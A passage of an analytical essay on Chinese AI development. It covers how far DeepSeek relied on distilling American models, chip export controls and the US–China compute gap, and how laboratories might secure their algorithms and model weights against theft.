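R1-Zero, which learned to reason without worked examples, is the best evidence that DeepSeek did not need another company's reasoning traces. As Interconnects explains, reinforcement learning requires answers generated by the model being trained, so a rival's outputs cannot replace them. R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers during training, 35 times the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

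American outputs could have helped more when the engineers turned R1-Zero into R1 with further training examples. But R1 was barely better than R1-Zero at competition mathematics, and Guo and colleagues report that it did four points worse on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The programming contest rating rose from 1,444 for R1-Zero to 2,029 for R1, but some of that improvement came from the second round of reinforcement learning. Even if DeepSeek had copied every added example, copying would explain little of R1's skill at mathematics.

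Estimates for later models depend on how much text each exchange contained. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gave 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax together. He thought this much data could meaningfully improve a model in the later stages of training, but he did not consider distillation a crucial factor even for these two companies. He expected DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have a negligible effect on its next model, V4.

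That may be too confident. On Lambert's assumption, DeepSeek collected about 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, while his team used 20 billion tokens of examples to fine-tune a model called Olmo 3. A few thousand well-chosen examples were enough to make R1's reasoning more readable, so a small dataset can matter. Anthropic could also count only the exchanges with Claude that it detected. However, Lambert notes that training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes the student worse, and that finding out which outputs help is a research problem.

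In April 2026, Toner thought there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that distillation was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so closely. She told the senators that several other factors, some legitimate and some not, were "at least as important". She also said that public information did not show how much distillation helped.

Five months later, the agencies drew the stronger conclusion that distillation was the core of Chinese development, which they inferred from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large campaign shows that a company badly wanted the data, but the data may have added little to what the company could do by itself. Unless the agencies have unpublished measurements of the benefit, Toner's assessment fits DeepSeek better.

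Chinese laboratories also differ in how much they need other companies' outputs. Interconnected, a newsletter by the investor Kevin Xu, argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack good data, while those inside large technology companies can use data from their parent company's products. The agencies have since accused Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, of distilling, so laboratories with plenty of data may still do it.

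Comparing models' answers cannot settle how much each company copied. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) tries to measure distillation by how closely models' answers resemble each other and whether a model can be made to misstate its identity. Most models showed a high degree of distillation, except Claude, Gemini and Doubao, which belongs to the Chinese company ByteDance. But a model can pick up another's phrases from web pages, so a high score does not prove that its developer copied on purpose.

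### Is distillation espionage?

The Washington Examiner, in *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), called distillation espionage when it reported on a White House memo that April. Aschenbrenner had in mind theft from inside a laboratory, whereas a company distils a model by putting questions to a product that the laboratory sells.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all treated the Chinese distillation they detected as a violation of their terms of service, and so a breach of contract. Toner thinks it might also count as theft of trade secrets if it let a company recreate a competitor's training data. American companies also distill competitors' models. According to Interconnects, when a lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, he answered "Partly". Lambert would call the Chinese companies' conduct abuse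 of access, because distillation itself is standard in the industry. The Institute for Law & AI also accepts ordinary distillation but thinks some Chinese developers have gone well beyond it.

Distillation gives some support to Aschenbrenner's view that China would depend on American work. Chinese laboratories could use synthetic data from American models to get past the data wall without learning the American methods for making it. An article in Just Security cited the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic to argue that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

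A company that relies on distillation will also struggle to take the lead, since someone else has to build the better model first. Epoch AI, a research group, says that training on rivals' outputs mainly helps a laboratory catch up, and that only better algorithms and data of its own give it a chance to overtake them. Xu suggests that cutting Chinese companies off from rivals' outputs might help them in the long run, because they would have to learn the techniques they now avoid.

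Aschenbrenner's proposed security measures also would not prevent distillation from a model on general sale. Even if a laboratory guarded its weights perfectly and vetted every employee, a rival could still learn from the answers it sells. The measures would protect a model that the laboratory kept for its own use, which was the case he worried about most.

The agencies therefore recommend different defences. They want companies to detect suspicious use, share intelligence about it and subtly alter their replies to suspected distillers. Toner warns that strict measures would also catch legitimate customers, and that focusing on distillation could draw effort away from protecting weights and secrets. Anthropic already refuses to sell Claude in China, but this did not prevent the campaigns it reported. A laboratory could stop selling direct access to its best models and offer them only inside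 its own products, but Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will do so soon.

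## Do chips and laboratory security still matter if DeepSeek can innovate?

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%, presumably because investors thought that good AI would now need fewer chips. But Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that month in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek's success made limits on China's chip supply more important.

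### A trend of falling costs

Amodei guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year. On that trend, a model as good as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or OpenAI's GPT-4o should have cost three to four times less to train by the time V3 came out. He also thought V3 was worse than both, and that a model that much worse should cost about half as much to train. V3 could therefore have cost about eight times less than the American models and still only have kept up with the trend.

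He says Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. V3 was on the trend if Sonnet cost about $45 million, which is eight times V3's $5.6 million, and behind it if Sonnet cost less.

Both factors are guesses by the head of a competing company that supports export controls. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, cites a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms. At that rate, V3 would have beaten the trend if Sonnet cost more than about $33 million. V3 was probably close to the trend, but outsiders can't tell whether it was ahead or behind.

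Amodei still called V3's engineering innovative and thought it significant that a Chinese company had been the first to show the expected savings. But he pointed out that a company that learns to train the same model for a third of the price usually spends the full price on a better one, so savings don't lead AI companies to buy fewer chips. American laboratories would adopt whatever was new in DeepSeek's methods and apply it to far more chips.

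DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, also thought chips mattered. In July 2024 he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company's problem had never been money, but bans on shipments of advanced chips. Amodei thought DeepSeek had not been much shorter of chips than American companies, and credited its inventions to talented engineers. The two views are compatible if DeepSeek had enough chips for V3 but expected to need many more for later models.

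### Which chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. It also owned some older A100s, which it used for preparatory work on R1.

DeepSeek's total stock of chips was much larger. Amodei cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of 50,000 chips from Nvidia's Hopper generation, a mix of H800s, H20s and H100s. The H800s were probably shipped before they were banned. The H20s, which are weaker at training, were still legal to export to China in January 2025. The H100s had been illegal to export there since their release, so any that DeepSeek had must have been smuggled. Nvidia said that DeepSeek's advances fully complied with the export controls. The public evidence does not show how many of the 50,000 were H100s.

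If the estimate is right, these chips cost about $1 billion, and DeepSeek had a third to a half as many chips as Amodei guessed the major American companies had. V3 therefore shows what a skilled company can do with a moderately large supply of chips. It is weak evidence that such a company could keep up if it had only a small fraction of its competitors' supply, which is closer to China's position in 2026.

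### The compute gap in late 2026

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of China's largest AI data centres. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, written for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate that its computing capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. They used satellite images to identify the cooling equipment on each building, worked out how much power the computers inside could draw, and assumed that Huawei had filled the buildings with the chips it was selling at the time.

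Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, or about 12% at the top of the range. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

The gap in chip production is wider. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much more powerful, so its output would equal the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's would equal 880,000, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Huawei's less mature software probably makes the real gap larger.

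This comparison overstates China's disadvantage, because Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips. They rent many of these chips in overseas data centres, a practice the United States began to restrict with a licensing rule on 19 November. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot AI expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it can no longer rent these chips. Z.AI, another Chinese developer, may have to delay its next flagship model until 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) lists DeepSeek among the companies with stalled flagship models.

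### The forecast that China would outbuild America

The same figures count against Aschenbrenner's forecast. He was roughly right that Huawei's chips cost two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance; Epoch AI's figures for the newest chips suggest about 3.4 times. But he assumed China could overcome the chip shortage by paying more, when the main limit has been how many chips Huawei can make.

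Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip's processor. Epoch AI estimates that with only Chinese-made memory of this kind, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's own supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11%. Huawei's leading chip of 2025 used processors from Taiwan's TSMC and memory from South Korea. China has plenty of electricity, so chips are the scarcer resource there, contrary to what Aschenbrenner expected.

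In his defence, the United States restricted exports of this memory only in December 2024, six months after he published his essays. China could also still catch up in the 2030s. But Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Unless that estimate is badly wrong, China cannot outbuild America this decade, and its progress will depend more on better algorithms, whether Chinese engineers invent or steal them.

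DeepSeek is nevertheless moving towards Huawei's chips. It plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to people cited in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026). Each chip has about half the computing performance of an H100, so the cluster would be about as powerful as Horinger. It would use half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

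Switching to Chinese chips has been difficult for DeepSeek. In 2025, SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that DeepSeek still produced most of its output for users on Western chips. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few years. Large-scale training on Chinese chips may already be possible, though. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

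### How far behind are DeepSeek's models?

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. V4 nearly matched OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, noted that DeepSeek's own paper put V4 three to six months behind. CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China, but it chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that DeepSeek could not have trained on.

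A lag of eight months is fairly typical for a Chinese model. According to Epoch AI, since 2023 Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, and every model at the frontier has been American. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have been about four months behind since January 2026.

The gap may have narrowed since CAISI's test. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash in September, and it scored higher on benchmarks than GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, but early outside tests suggested its main strength was its low price, according to Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate*. In October the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked a Moonshot model fourth in the world, three points behind the best American one, and ranked DeepSeek second in cybersecurity, according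 to 박 (2026), in the South Korean newspaper article *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격*.

The lag is smaller than China's shortage of chips would suggest. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that the compute used to train frontier models grows about fivefold a year. With the threefold gain from algorithms, effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, or about sixfold in eight months. By this rough measure, DeepSeek was behind by a factor of six, whereas Horinger is behind Colossus 2 by a factor of 14.

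Efficient methods could explain the difference, but so could rented Nvidia chips and distillation. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates what China achieves with its own compute, talent and data from what it gets from America, including smuggled chips, distillation and espionage. They think it is more useful to ask how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A Chinese laboratory that depended on American models would slow down too, while one that relied on its own methods could catch up.

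Chips would matter even if Chinese and American models were equally good. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would probably match American models that year, which did not happen by Epoch AI's measure. The paper also argued that America's larger stock of chips would still help the country get more economic benefit from AI. A country with ten times the chips can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

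### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose America has 10 units of physical compute and China has 1, and both start with equally efficient algorithms. Someone then finds a method that triples efficiency.

| What happens to the method | America's effective compute | China's effective compute | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has found it yet | 10 | 1 | 10 to 1 |
| China finds it and keeps it secret | 10 | 3 | 3.3 to 1 |
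| China publishes it and both use it | 30 | 3 | 10 to 1 |
| America finds it and keeps it secret | 30 | 1 | 30 to 1 |
| China steals America's secret | 30 | 3 | 10 to 1 |

When DeepSeek publishes a method, both countries' models improve, but China gains on America only until American laboratories adopt it. A method that American laboratories keep secret can triple America's 10-to-1 lead. China could bring the lead back to 10-to-1 by stealing the method or by inventing it independently, though inventing it would probably take longer. America would still have its advantage in chips in either case.

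A threefold gain rarely comes from one idea. Amodei wrote that frontier companies regularly find improvements, most often small ones of around 1.2 times. Six of these combine to give a gain of about three times. A careless conversation might give away one of them, but a spy with lasting access could pass on all six.

### Does a skilled rival make theft more dangerous?

Dubach used DeepSeek's success to argue that locking down the laboratories guards against the wrong threat. A defender of tighter security can reply that a skilled rival gets more out of what it steals. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that a stolen training recipe is valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use it. In the illustration, a less competent thief might get only a 1.5-fold gain from the stolen method, leaving the ratio at 20 to 1. DeepSeek's engineers could probably get the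 full gain.

But a skilled rival would also find many of the same methods without stealing them. The RAND report uses "shelf life" to mean how long a method stays valuable, which is until another laboratory discovers it or something better replaces it. Some methods give an advantage for only weeks, others for years. If DeepSeek would have found a method in four months, stealing it saves four months, whereas a weaker laboratory might never have found it.

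Companies also reveal some secrets by selling products that use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite reasoning models as an idea that outsiders can easily notice and copy. DeepSeek probably did this with R1 after OpenAI released o1. Subtle training tricks are more worth protecting because they may leave no trace in the finished model.

Strict secrecy can also slow a laboratory's own research. The RAND report describes five levels of protection for algorithmic secrets. The first two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds measures such as programmes to detect disloyal insiders. The top two include isolated, shielded workplaces and limits on researchers' travel and communication, and may require government help. The report warns that such measures are likely to change how laboratories work, and that researchers who can't discuss their work freely are less productive. It draws on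 the judgements of 20 experts and does not measure the slowdown.

A second invented example shows when secrecy would be worth slowing American progress. Suppose that without secrecy, American efficiency triples every year and China gets every method immediately, so the ratio stays at 10 to 1. Strict secrecy stops the leaks but slows American progress to 2.5-fold a year. If China can improve only 1.5-fold a year by itself, the ratio after two years is 10 × (2.5 ÷ 1.5)², or about 28 to 1. If China can also manage 2.5-fold, the ratio stays at 10 to 1, and secrecy has only reduced America's two-year gain from ninefold to 6.25-fold.

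Nobody has measured these rates, but DeepSeek's inventions suggest that China's own rate is closer to America's than Aschenbrenner assumed. That weakens the case for the strictest secrecy about methods but hardly affects the case for basic security. Basic security costs little and would have made it harder for the hacker to get into OpenAI's messages or for Ding to copy Google's files.

### Why stolen weights are a separate problem

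A thief who takes a model's weights needs only enough chips and engineering skill to run the model, and doesn't have to know how to train it. A laboratory eight months behind could reach the frontier in a day by stealing a leading model's weights. DeepSeek's talent for inventing training methods is therefore weak evidence of how much China could gain from such a theft.

DeepSeek's record makes older American weights less valuable to steal, because anyone can download V4 and a thief would gain little from a model that is no better. The most valuable targets are the newest models, especially those that laboratories have not released. If one of these could do AI research by itself, as Aschenbrenner feared, China's shortage of chips would limit how many copies a thief could run, but even a few thousand might speed up Chinese research considerably.

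Weights are also easier to guard than methods, because a company can keep them on a small number of secured servers, while methods exist in code, documents, conversations and people's memories. The RAND report, which extends the earlier *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), notes that a company might reasonably choose the fourth of five security levels for its weights and only the second for its methods. That would spare researchers most of the restrictions on their daily work.
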